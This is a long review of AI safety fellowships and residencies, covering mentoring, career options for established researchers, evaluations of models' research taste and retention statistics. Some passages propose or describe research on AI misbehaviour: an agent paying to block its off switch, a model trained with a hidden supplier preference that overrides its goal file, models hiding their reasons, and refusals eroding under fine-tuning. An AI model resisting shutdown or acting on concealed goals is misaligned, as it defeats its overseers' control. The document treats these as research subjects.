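The fellowship could test fellows' claims inexpensively by hiring a machine-learning engineer for two weeks per fellow, starting when the midpoint drafts are ready. For 12 fellows, that is 24 weeks, or about half a year's salary. Each fellow would have to name a claim in the draft that an experiment could count against. Thornley and the engineer could train a small agent to collect coins in a grid where it can also pay to block an off switch, then check whether it still ignores the switch in grids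 it has never seen. For the language agents paper, the engineer could train a model to favor one supplier whenever it buys something, then put it in an agent whose goal file says to buy from the cheapest. If the agent keeps paying more to the favored supplier, its files don't reliably predict what it will do.

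## Who sets the research question: mentors or the home field

The CAIS philosophers looked for their own questions, while Anthropic's fellows pick from ideas that mentors pitch. A mentor knows which questions matter to people who build AI systems, but may have no idea what a linguist can do. A linguist who chooses her own question may pick one that her colleagues would love but no alignment researcher needs.

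### Four ways to divide the choice

The linguist in the table is hypothetical and studies how listeners work out what a speaker has left unsaid. Her projects and the ways they fail are illustrative, but the hours are typical of the programs described below the table.

| Arrangement | Her project | What she must learn | Mentor's time | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's problem | A benchmark for catching models that hide their reasons | How to run and score tests on models | About 1 hour a week, plus designing the project | She becomes a junior programmer and never uses her linguistics |
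| Joint project | Whether readers notice when a model's written reasoning omits the real reason | Enough machine learning to argue about the design | 1 to 3 hours a week | Choosing takes a month, or ends in a compromise that neither likes |
| Her problem, with an adviser | A theory of what AI systems imply without saying | Which alignment problems the theory could affect | About 1 hour a week | Good linguistics that changes nothing in alignment |
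| Independent project | The same theory, or anything else | All of that, and what others have already tried | None, though organizers may do more | She repeats old work, or gets stuck and nobody notices |

Mentors at MATS set their own terms, so who chooses the research question varies within the program. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the mentors of a group building cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". Another mentor, who works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave, proposes several projects but will consider a fellow's own idea. Mentors from the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, choose the project together with their fellows. They usually meet for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon.

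The largest group at MATS starts with a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before they say which they want. Other programs could easily copy this, and it would help researchers from other fields most. A linguist might find out in three days that a project is nearly all programming, when she could otherwise take a month to admit it.

Mentors at ERA, another research fellowship, act more like advisers. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they give feedback in a weekly hour-long call, while a staff research manager keeps the project moving. Research managers can save mentors some time. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor credited research managers with four extra productive hours and valued their help at $3,000.

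Fully independent projects are rarer. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* used to say that people could apply with their own proposals, but that this was likely to be more selective than applying to a mentor. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027 doesn't mention the option.

### What PIBBSS found in 2022

About 11 of the 20 fellows in the first PIBBSS cohort worked on agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds (questions about how minds work and whether an AI system could matter morally). PIBBSS judged that these projects made valuable progress most consistently, though it thought only about half of the nine projects had gained real momentum.

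PIBBSS said this was because these fellows already shared a vocabulary with alignment researchers, so the program only had to nudge them toward the versions of their questions that matter for alignment.

Five other fellows tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to present-day machine learning. Their progress varied more, and their mentors were less excited by the results. Success was "strongly correlated" with fellows' prior knowledge of machine learning.

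Five projects are too few to establish much of a correlation. PIBBSS didn't say how many succeeded, but if two did, and only the fellows behind them knew machine learning, a match that neat would still happen by chance one time in ten. The organizers were also judging only 20 people, whom they had chosen themselves. The finding is believable mainly because it's easy to see how a lack of machine-learning knowledge could spoil a promising analogy.

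### How an analogy from evolution holds and breaks

Suppose an evolutionary biologist wants to know whether a model will still refuse dangerous requests after a company trains it further on tax questions. She thinks of cavefish, many of which have lost their eyes over generations in the dark. In a cave, a fish with a damaged eye gene can breed as well as any other, so the damage accumulates.

The comparison holds in one important way. Training on tax questions does nothing to maintain refusals, just as natural selection stops maintaining eyes once they no longer help a fish breed. The biologist therefore predicts that continued training on any subject will steadily weaken refusals.

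It fails when she asks where the damage comes from. Genes mutate at random whether or not the animal needs them. If a gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking in each generation, and selection doesn't remove the broken copies, only 37% of lineages will still have a working copy after 100,000 generations. Training doesn't damage a model's weights at random. In the simplest method, each step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the error on the current examples would change if the weight moved slightly. If a weight has no effect on the answers to tax questions, its gradient on those questions is zero, so even a million steps of training on them won't change it.

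Refusals can still disappear if they share weights with the tax answers. Suppose a model refuses whenever two weights add up to more than 3, and both start at 2. The tax answers depend on only one of them, and training moves it to 0.5. The total falls from 4 to 2.5, so the model stops refusing.

Biologists use the term pleiotropy for something similar, when one gene affects several traits. In some cavefish, the same genetic changes that enlarge the jaw and taste buds also shrink the eyes. So the biologist's fish were a good choice, but she started with the wrong explanation of their blindness.

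She would be unlikely to guess that many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99999, the weight will be at 99% of its original size after 1,000 steps and 37% after 100,000, which matches the share of working genes. Her original prediction might therefore be partly right for a very long training run but almost entirely wrong for a short one.

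She could distinguish between the two explanations by training separate copies of the model on tax, chemistry and poetry for the same number of steps, then counting each copy's refusals. Steady decay would affect all three copies about equally, while shared weights would probably affect some much more than others. The experiment is simple, but she has to know about gradients and weight decay to see why it's the right one. PIBBSS thought that the lack of this kind of detailed, part-by-part comparison held up transfers from evolutionary theory to deep learning.

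PIBBSS planned more teaching and decided to give more weight to earlier machine learning experience when choosing fellows for such projects. A biologist would then find it harder to get in, but one who did would have a better chance of finishing with something useful.

### Was it worth the mentors' time?

Ten of the 14 mentors in 2022 answered a survey. Eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those said it was better. Even if all four who didn't reply disagreed, those eight would still be 57% of the mentors. The mentors valued new perspectives on their own research, possible collaborators and concrete results. But they had volunteered, so the figures probably leave out busy researchers who doubted the idea.

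In PIBBSS's review of its 2024 program, six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at least 7 out of 10. Most also found mentoring more useful than their typical work.

Good fellows can need little help from their mentors. One mentor told Nora and Dusan in 2023 that a fellow sent pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week with very little guidance. Another mentor had only a general enthusiasm for the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow turned it into several possible projects, picked one and carried it out. Their meetings were mostly weekly updates, encouragement and offers of contacts.

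A handful of the 18 fellows that year had no mentor. To qualify, they needed a research direction that excited the organizers and good evidence that they could work independently. Nora and Dusan thought this "essentially worked well" and could ease the shortage of mentors. They didn't compare these fellows' results with the others', and they had picked the people most likely to manage alone, so this doesn't show that an average fellow could do without a mentor. PIBBSS had also considered replacing some of the mentors' time with help from organizers, other fellows or junior AI researchers.

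### The pull of the home field

Even a fellow who is free to choose any question may choose one with a hiring committee in mind. A neuroscientist who will apply for jobs in the fall has good reason to pick a topic that neuroscientists care about and to save her results for a journal. Posting them on a forum during the fellowship might get her useful criticism within days, but it won't help her application much.

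PIBBSS saw these pressures affect what fellows studied, how they published, and how much time they gave to their projects. It planned to encourage fellows to release unfinished work, and to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. Encouraging early releases is the better remedy, because almost anyone with a promising career in another field has conflicting incentives, and strict screening would exclude many of the people the program was created to attract.

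Some alignment researchers would encourage the home field's influence. Krueger's *Publish or perish* argues that people in alignment should make their work readable to academics and publish it where academics look. A supportive commenter said reviewers would quickly demolish some forum work because it repeats research its authors had never heard of. Others complained that the community often ignores relevant work in other fields. A fellow from one of those fields is well placed to fix this, but a program makes it harder if it discourages her from writing for her old colleagues.

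The best opposing argument in the comments came from a researcher who works on both neuroscience and alignment. He thought that, for some projects, getting into a machine-learning conference could take enough time to halve the amount of research done. He also thought his posts had reached far more neuroscientists than journal papers would have. He sometimes reads a paper closely, contacts its author, and learns that he may be its first careful reader apart from close collaborators and referees. But another commenter pointed out that the researcher already had a doctorate and that few people contact strangers as energetically as he does.

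The case for academic publication is strongest where a program wants links between fields. The special issue that grew out of the CAIS fellowship brought in 13 papers by philosophers CAIS hadn't paid, which forum posts probably wouldn't have done. Fellows also need publications themselves. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, more than 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle.

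A fellow can usually post a short report during the program and submit a paper afterwards. A new journal, the Alignment Journal, may eventually make this easier. In *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel say they want careful theoretical work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and aim to make decisions much faster than a traditional journal. They were inviting selected papers first and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

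Unlike ILIAD's proceedings, the journal won't let authors publish the same work in another journal, so a fellow from biology would have to choose between reaching alignment readers and reaching biologists. Philosophers may also have to wait before they can publish there, because an organizer commenting on the journal's announcement called it "a bit perilous" for a new technical journal to include fields with less objective standards.

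### Refine, an attempt to do without specialist mentors

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, worried more about the influence of mentors than of universities. Its *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that people who learn alignment from an established researcher also learn to see the problem as that researcher does, which makes it hard for them to think of a very different approach. In response, Conjecture created Refine, a three-month incubator for people who wanted to develop their own ideas about alignment.

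Five people took part from August to October 2022. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing. The organizer served as a "generalist mentor" rather than a specialist, and was meant to see the value and the flaws in almost any approach. If an idea reached a dead end, the participant wrote it up and started another.

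Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own research, but in directions close to existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

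The organizer thought that Refine had advertised in the wrong places. It had recruited through effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, where it was unlikely to reach linguists or sociologists. It had also been slow to give participants a thorough understanding of the problem, and a lot of mentoring time went into translating their ideas into forms that mattered for alignment. Something similar happened at PIBBSS with machine learning. Even without a specialist mentor, participants need someone to explain what an idea has to achieve.

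Conjecture gave several reasons for not running a second cohort:

- Refine would have needed more work to meet its own goal.
- MATS was expanding, and seemed willing to adopt some of Refine's ideas.
- The organizer thought his own research was more neglected than training was.
- He had also come to doubt the goal, since training people to find new approaches leaves the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to somebody else.

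Refine's results don't show that independence doesn't work. If one talented person in ten could develop a radically new agenda in three months, which seems optimistic, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. Refine's five participants also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, whereas much of the PIBBSS fellows' work from that summer was still unpublished when the PIBBSS organizers reviewed their program. All five Refine participants said the program had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

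Refine also did not test what happens when established scientists bring their own questions, because four of its five participants had already worked on alignment or thought about it a lot.

AFFINE, a more recent month-long seminar on alignment theory, tried a different way to reduce dependence on mentors. Its 30 participants used an app to say which topics they could explain, and learned mostly from one another. The organizers expect AI systems to become much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding the right question, so they wanted participants to practice finding questions. At first the participants kept trying to produce results, and relaxed only when the organizers told them plainly that nobody expected any. AFFINE did have mentors for talks and advice, and next time the organizers want to give each fellow a mentor as a regular contact.

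### Choosing an arrangement

An organizer can choose by asking these questions in order. This rule is a judgment based on thin evidence, so it is only a starting point.

1. Has the fellow already completed a substantial piece of research, such as most of a doctorate? If not, give them a mentor's problem. Fellows with little research experience struggled at PIBBSS, and choosing a good question is one of the hardest research skills.
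2. Does the project depend on how trained AI systems actually behave? If not, let the fellow keep their own question and meet an adviser for an hour a week. This suits a decision theorist working on agent foundations.
3. If it does, can the fellow train and test a small model? If so, design the project jointly. If not, start with a mentor's problem that needs the fellow's expertise, and let them change it after the first experiment.

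Seniority can change the third answer. A professor of evolutionary biology won't want to spend the summer as a beginner, and shouldn't have to. She could keep her question about refusals and work with a junior machine-learning researcher, who would run the experiments and tell her about weight decay. They might then need to meet with a specialist mentor only every other week.

Programs should grant full independence only to people who have done original research alone and know what alignment researchers have already tried. At least one specialist outside the program should also think the question is worth answering. The MATS Residency promises established researchers this kind of independence.

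The organizer should revisit the arrangement after three weeks, when nine weeks remain and there is still time to change the question. If a fellow with an adviser can't yet name an alignment researcher who would use the result, the adviser should help redesign the project. If a fellow working on a mentor's problem hasn't used anything from their own field, the mentor should ask what a colleague in that field would do differently.

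## Residencies, sabbaticals and visiting posts for established researchers

A professor who can choose her research question still has to find time to work on it. She has courses to teach, doctoral students to supervise and a grant to run. A summer fellowship designed for students doesn't free her from these duties.

### What a student program leaves out

Established researchers need leave, and universities often want a year's notice of a sabbatical. AI companies recruit much faster. At an information session (OpenAI, 2025), the manager of OpenAI's residency for scientists new to AI said residents should be able to start 60 to 100 days after the advertisement, which is difficult for anyone teaching a course in the spring. Established researchers also need something close to their current salary, since their household spending has probably risen to match it.

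It is harder to ask for time to learn at 50 than at 25. Someone who has run a laboratory for 20 years may not want to ask a recent graduate what a gradient is, so it helps if the program makes study an official part of the job. She will also want to know what posts she could take afterward. A student can go from a fellowship to almost any junior post, but there are far fewer senior posts, and a professor who gives up tenure may never get it back.

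An established researcher also has people who depend on her. A doctoral student with two years left can't easily change supervisors. In the United States, the lead researcher on a federal grant generally needs the agency's approval to be away from the project for more than three months. Permission to spend half a day a week with her old group might therefore matter more to her than another $50,000.

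### The posts on offer

| Post | Length | Pay | Fit with an academic career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Residency | Six weeks, three months or six months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | A summer or a semester away |
| MATS Residency, Bridge track | 6 to 24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | A sabbatical or longer leave |
| Fields Institute postdoc, Toronto | Two years | 70,000–90,000 Canadian dollars a year | The years just after a doctorate |
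| Astra Fellowship, Constellation | Five months | $8,400 a month | Someone planning to leave academia |

The Anthropic Residency is for professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and staff-level engineers. Each resident gets a mentor, a computing budget and set time for self-study. Anthropic prefers residents to work in San Francisco but allows remote work, especially on shorter placements. The residency pays £265,000 to £375,000 a year in Britain, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job board's summary of the British advertisement.

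Applicants don't need a background in machine learning, but they may still need to program well. Jobmeerkat lists a technical assessment among the application steps, and Anthropic wants people who can implement ideas quickly. A theorist who hasn't programmed since graduate school may want to ask what the assessment covers. She may also want to ask which team she would join, because the residency includes work on machine-learning systems as well as on alignment.

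MATS offers less per month but for much longer. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* promises residents substantial independence and computing power with no preset limit. Residents must spend at least a third of their time at an office in London, Berkeley or Washington. MATS will pay up to $25,000 toward relocation, including part of the cost of moving a partner and children, and will consider part-time arrangements for academics on sabbatical.

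The MATS residency has three tracks that share 30 places a year. Anchor is for people who already know AI safety well and want a staff research post, Incubation is for those founding a new research agenda or organization, and Bridge is for people already established in other fields. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes Bridge as a "supported sabbatical" of up to two years. Newcomers start with an orientation week, and a "Placement Desk" tracks openings and writes referral letters. MATS warns that Bridge is not for people new to research.

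Bridge is also open to more disciplines. MATS names epidemiology, tort law, labor economics and philosophy among the fields it wants, whereas Anthropic's residency is for quantitative people. A law professor who would rather work at a company could apply for Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which pays at nearly the same annual rate. But an outside firm would formally employ her, and Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for the fellowship.

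The Toronto post is the mathematics position that PrincInt runs with the Fields Institute, and its salary suits a recent graduate better than a professor. cleverhack lists the Astra Fellowship as a route into full-time AI safety work, with no previous experience in the field required. PIBBSS has also taken on affiliates, whom it supports for longer than a fellowship while they pursue their own research agendas, which might suit someone between posts.

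MATS mentions several other hosts for people who want to work at an institute, including Constellation, which offers visiting fellowships, and CHAI, a center at the University of California, Berkeley. A professor on a paid sabbatical may not need a second salary, so a visiting post that provides only a desk near people who work on alignment could be enough. She would have few obligations to her hosts if her interests changed.

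### Earlier company residencies

OpenAI started its residency in 2022 by merging two older programs, one of which was for people from related sciences. The residency lasted six months and accepted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists who could already program well. A mentor worked closely with each resident for the first 60 to 90 days, before the resident took on a major project. Academics had to take formal leave from their universities.

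OpenAI hoped to keep all its residents. The manager said that not all of them became permanent staff but the success rate was very high. She gave no figure, though OpenAI had enough residents to calculate one (10 to 20 at any time, or roughly 20 to 40 a year). One former resident, a mathematician who had worked at hedge funds, had been a research scientist there for 15 months when he spoke at the session.

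Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about alignment. Residents joined teams across the company, including those that built its image and video generators, so a physicist who stayed might never have worked on safety.

Anthropic earlier advertised a position called *Resident*, which lasted 6 to 12 months, and expected applicants to have taught themselves enough deep learning to implement the basic methods. There seem to be no published results from that residency. The 2026 residency drops the deep learning requirement and lasts at most 6 months, so its residents may have to learn more in less time.

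Anthropic notes that many senior people in AI research started out as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists, which shows that the move is possible. But that group leaves out people who tried the move and returned to their original fields, and the move may be easier for a postdoc than for a head of department.

### Is senior judgment what matters most now?

Anthropic also argues that it should recruit senior people now because, as models improve, AI research increasingly depends on people who can set an agenda and tell which projects deserve the effort. It thinks many senior scientists in quantitative fields can already do this. If this is right, a professor of fluid dynamics could be more useful to the company than a talented young programmer, since Claude can write the code.

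Anthropic's hiring fits this argument. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on implementation and technical expertise in a particular domain. So the company evidently believes what it tells applicants. But because managers now value domain expertise less, the professor's judgment has to be good outside fluid dynamics too.

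#### Choosing experiments

Models are also getting better at some kinds of judgment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide "research taste" into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and test the last two. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and recruited 24 experts with research experience in the relevant areas, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

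The experts and the models described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which programmed it, ran it on a single chip and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. Because neither the experts nor the models wrote any code, a good programmer with poor ideas had no advantage.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a model would need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

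Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months. If that continued, it would rise sixteenfold during a one-year sabbatical. This is only an extrapolation, and the quality of the models' final results has doubled much more slowly, about every 15 months. Still, a physicist new to AI would probably have done worse than the experts, so choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem is a poor reason to hire her.

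#### What the test leaves out

The problems in TasteVal were fixed in advance, so it didn't test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. Each problem also came with a quick, reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had not tried this harder version. But much of alignment research looks more like the harder version. For example, no one can reliably score whether a model is honest about things that people can't check.

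The models also neglected random variation between runs, a weakness any experimental physicist would recognize. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the best human attempts began by measuring how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. If three identical runs score 71, 73 and 75, a single score of 76 is very weak evidence that a new method is better.

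Originality is a less convincing argument for using people rather than models. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a truly new component, nor did any of the experts' submissions. People may well be more inventive over a year, but this test showed no sign of it over 40 hours of computing.

#### Choosing problems

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) separately tests how well models judge which research is worth doing. It compares their preferences between research proposals with scores from experienced AI safety researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error for each model was about 10 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

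The human researchers reached 77% agreement only after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences, and then kept only confident judgments and pairs with clearly different scores. Before the discussion, they agreed just 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If specialists disagree this much, a professor from another field can't assume that her sense of a good problem will carry over. But a low score wouldn't prove her wrong, because the test measures agreement with people already in the field, and she may have seen something they missed.

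In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its researchers distinguished between taste where results are easy to verify and taste where they are hard to verify. Models seem to be much further ahead on the first kind. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure and improved the scores for all of them without making the models less capable. But other researchers had already decided how to measure each failure.

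Anthropic's reason is strongest if "judgment" means finding a neglected problem and a fair way to measure progress on it. There is little direct evidence yet that professors from other sciences can do this for alignment, but it is a reasonable bet because they have done it for years in their own fields.

Anthropic hires residents for their ability to frame a research agenda, but has them work on problems its own researchers have outlined. That makes sense for six weeks, but a six-month resident could spend four months on a company problem and the last two developing one of her own. MATS asks Bridge applicants for a research plan before they arrive, which gives them more freedom but requires newcomers to propose something when they know least about the field. It would be sensible to let them replace the plan after the first 12 weeks.

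### A physics professor's three options

Suppose a tenured professor in the American Midwest studies turbulence and wonders whether her methods for finding patterns in chaotic flows could help monitor neural networks. Her university pays her $180,000 for nine months' work and leaves her summers free. She has two doctoral students and a partner with a local job, and she is due a sabbatical at half pay. In the table, we assume that she is accepted wherever she applies and needs four weeks to learn the basics of machine learning.

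| | Six weeks at Anthropic, in summer | A year at MATS, on unpaid leave | Resignation, then six months at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over 12 months | $220,000–$238,000, including her salary | $155,000–$285,000 | $175,000–$250,000, with nothing certain after month six |
| Weeks left for research | 2 | About 44 | About 22 |
| Her students | Barely affected | Need a second supervisor | Need a new supervisor |
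| Way back | None needed | Her old job | A new application for a professorship |

The six-week visit carries almost no risk, but it leaves only two weeks for research, which is too little to produce much. (Iliad replaced its own six-week residency within months.) She could double the research time by doing two of the four weeks of study in the spring. Even then, she would mainly learn whether she enjoys the work and whether anyone at Anthropic finds her idea useful, which is worth knowing before she disrupts her family's life for a year.

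The sabbatical gives her time for a real project. If her university let her combine its half pay with a MATS salary, she would earn $245,000 to $375,000, but many universities limit outside pay during a sabbatical. Many also require people who don't come back to repay their sabbatical pay, in her case $90,000. If she thinks she might stay in AI, unpaid leave could be the better choice. Her partner wouldn't have to move, because MATS requires her to spend only four of the 12 months at one of its offices.

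Timing might be the bigger problem. The first MATS intake opened in late August, and in *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, MATS promises final decisions by the end of the year, about four months later. The next window opens in March 2027. If decisions take as long then, she will hear in July, too late for most departments to find someone to teach her fall courses. She should probably ask for a start in January 2028 and tell her department now.

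If she resigned, six months at Anthropic at a rate of $400,000 a year would pay her $200,000, which is $110,000 more than her university salary for the same period. That difference equals about seven months of her old pay, so if she took longer than that to find another job, she would be worse off financially, even before counting the loss of tenure. Most full-time research jobs at Anthropic also require a move to San Francisco, so her partner would have to give up a job or live apart from her. If she wanted to return to physics, she would compete with people who had spent those months publishing in it.

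Her best plan is probably to visit for a summer, then take a year of leave, and resign only once she has a permanent offer. Leave doesn't have to lead to a company job. Aaronson, for example, went back from OpenAI to a funded alignment group at his own university. Resigning early makes sense mainly if her university refuses leave and she already knows, perhaps from a visit, that she wants to change fields.

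### Records to keep from the first day

Neither 2026 residency has results yet. Anthropic has just stopped taking applications, and MATS expects its first residents in early 2027, so there is still time to decide what to record while people's memories and motives are fresh.

MATS has made a good start. MATS asks every applicant what they would do without a place, and that answer is much more useful before the decision than two years after it. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, residents submit a package of completed work and evidence at the end of each research block, usually 12 weeks. A panel judges the evidence itself as well as the written update. Both residencies could add a few items at little cost:

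- The resident's post and pay before arrival, the kind of leave she took, and the date by which she must return or resign.
- Who proposed her research question, and who changed it later.
- How many weeks passed before she ran an experiment that she had designed herself.
- What happened to her doctoral students, including whether any of them took up alignment.
- The team or subject she went to afterwards, since "still in AI" could mean working on a video generator.

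The staff could also test whether a resident's judgment about alignment improves. Each resident could judge half of the TASTE proposals on arrival and the other half on leaving, with the halves swapped for every second resident. One person's score on 46 pairs could easily move by 10 points through luck, but the average over 20 residents would vary much less. The staff should record which proposals a resident ranked very differently from the specialists, and check two years later who was right.

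These records need a separate category for professors who return to their universities. A professor who then spends a third of her research time on alignment and trains two doctoral students in it may add more to the field than one more employee at a company would. Anthropic, however, wants residents to be able to continue in AI research full-time, and judged by that aim she may look like a failure.

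## Finding out who stayed and what they went on to do

Two honest people may disagree about whether a professor "stayed in alignment" after her residency. Programs usually publish a single retention rate and seldom explain how they calculated it.

### Four decisions behind a retention rate

Before counting anyone, an organizer has to decide:

- which alumni to include: everyone who started, everyone who finished, or only those who answer a survey
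- what counts as alignment work, and how much of it a person must do
- how long to wait
- what to assume about people who don't reply

Suppose 20 fellows finish a program, and two years later the organizers ask them what they are doing. The table sorts them under three reasonable definitions of who stayed.

| Situation after two years | Fellows | Full-time alignment research, with silence counted as leaving | At least a day a week on alignment, among those who replied | Any AI safety work, among those who replied |
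|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time alignment job | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-time alignment research on a grant | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Home-field post, with a day or two a week on alignment | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI governance | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Home field only | 4 | No | No | No |
| No reply | 4 | No | Left out | Left out |
| Retention | 20 | 7 of 20, or 35% | 10 of 16, or 63% | 12 of 16, or 75% |

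Neither program has cheated, but a funder who saw 35% from one and 75% from the other would probably fund the second, even if the two cohorts were identical.

A cross-disciplinary program would do best to count everyone who started, ask them after two years whether they spend at least a day a week on alignment research, and give a range to allow for those who don't reply. The rate for the invented cohort would be between 50%, if none of the four who didn't reply still work on alignment, and 70%, if all of them do.

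Six months is too early to check who stayed, because someone on a second fellowship would count as having stayed but may have no work in the field a year later. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current and past fellows of nine programs and found that 72, or 11%, had gone on to another fellowship.

Organizers also need to record how involved people already were in AI safety when they joined. Five of the 31 PIBBSS alumni in Clay's sample had already done another AI safety fellowship. A program can help keep people like these in the field, but its organizers can't claim to have brought them into it.

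### What the programs report

In its review of the 2022 program, PIBBSS judged that 11 to 15 of the 20 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. It also believed it had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 fellows, since many of them had known little or nothing about the subject. The exposure estimate doesn't measure retention, because a biologist can learn a lot about alignment in one summer and never work on it again. Before the program, people commonly doubted that fellows from such different fields would commit to alignment for long. The organizers had seen no sign of this problem but said it was largely too early to tell.

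Nora and Dusan were more confident about the 2023 cohort. They were "positively surprised" by how many fellows seemed committed to working on AI risk, though they were writing within months of the program's end. Some fellows had gone on to teach university courses on AI safety, and others had joined the Astra Fellowship or organizations such as Apart. A few had become research affiliates of PIBBSS. Affiliates are clearly still in the field, but PIBBSS is paying for them to be there, so it should count them separately. PIBBSS does not seem to have published how many of its more than 73 alumni still work on alignment.

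Anthropic instead publishes a hiring rate, and announced that more than 40% of its first cohort of fellows joined the company full-time. It had planned that cohort for 10 to 15 people, so just over 40% would mean five to seven. Its later figure, over 35% of all past fellows, covers many more people. Neither figure measures how many fellows stayed in alignment, because both would include a fellow who joined an Anthropic product team and leave out one who now does alignment research at a university.

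MATS has surveyed its alumni more often than the others, so it makes a useful comparison. But most of its fellows come from technical subjects and have more alignment jobs open to them than a philosopher or an ecologist does. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 alumni of the first four programs answered a survey in 2024, and 78% of them were still working on alignment (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently).

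Those 72 people were only 46% of the alumni, so there must have been about 157 in all. Around 56 said they were still in the field. The true rate was therefore somewhere between 36%, if none of the other 85 were, and 90%, if all of them were. MATS could have narrowed this range with little effort by phoning 20 of the 85, chosen at random. If ten of those 20 were doing alignment work, the best estimate for all the alumni would be 63%.

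MATS's latest published survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is harder to use. MATS received 123 replies and broke down 106 of them by cohort. The percentages in its table imply that 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organization and 86 at a frontier AI company, so at least 81 people must have been counted in both groups. But in its summary of the same survey, MATS gives the share working at AI safety organizations as "50–80%+". Nearly a third of the 106 came from the most recent cohort, which had barely finished. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound.

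*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for the program, puts the share of alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%. A later call for applications gives the same figure only for people who graduated before 2025, which is a better claim because it excludes recent graduates, who have had little time to leave the field. Both figures cover "safety or security", which is much broader than alignment. The share also depends on how much work a person must do to be counted. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that within five months of one MATS program, 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work, so MATS could fairly have advertised either 61% or 83%.

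Clay also arrived at about 80%, for alumni of all nine programs. He called this a rough indication because he had worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as AI safety. He could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimated was a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that people who leave the field may drop the fellowship from their profiles. If Clay's sample covered 40% of alumni, and only half of the people he missed had stayed, the overall rate would be 62%.

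| Program | Figure | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 11–15 of 20 with significant exposure | Whole cohort, judged by the organizers |
| PIBBSS, 2023 onward | No rate | – |
| CAIS philosophers, 2023 | No rate | – |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | Over 40% joined Anthropic | Apparently the whole cohort |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% in alignment | The 46% of alumni who replied |
| MATS, 2026 call | 80% in AI safety or security | Alumni from before 2025 |
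| Nine fellowships, by Clay | About 80% in AI safety | Alumni who list the fellowship on LinkedIn |

The figures near 80% are not fully independent, because MATS alumni make up a third of Clay's sample. Nobody has published a comparable rate for people who came from philosophy, biology or law.

### Following 26 people through public pages

Without surveys, an outsider can only look for traces of what each person did next. The next table shows the results of this search for 14 of the 18 PIBBSS fellows from 2023 and for 12 of the CAIS philosophers, whose names appear in the program's news or in their later work.

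A current post counts only if an up-to-date page from the employer or host confirms it. Work is recent if it first appeared in 2025 or later, so a 2023 draft that a journal printed in 2025 doesn't count. Work on making AI systems behave as intended is coded "alignment", and other work on preventing harm from AI is coded "wider AI safety".

| Person | Program | Present post | Recent work | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
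| Gabriel Weil | PIBBSS | Associate professor of law, Touro University | Article on AI liability | Wider AI safety |
| Cecilia Wood | PIBBSS | Doctoral candidate in economics, LSE | Economics topics for the Alignment Project | Alignment |
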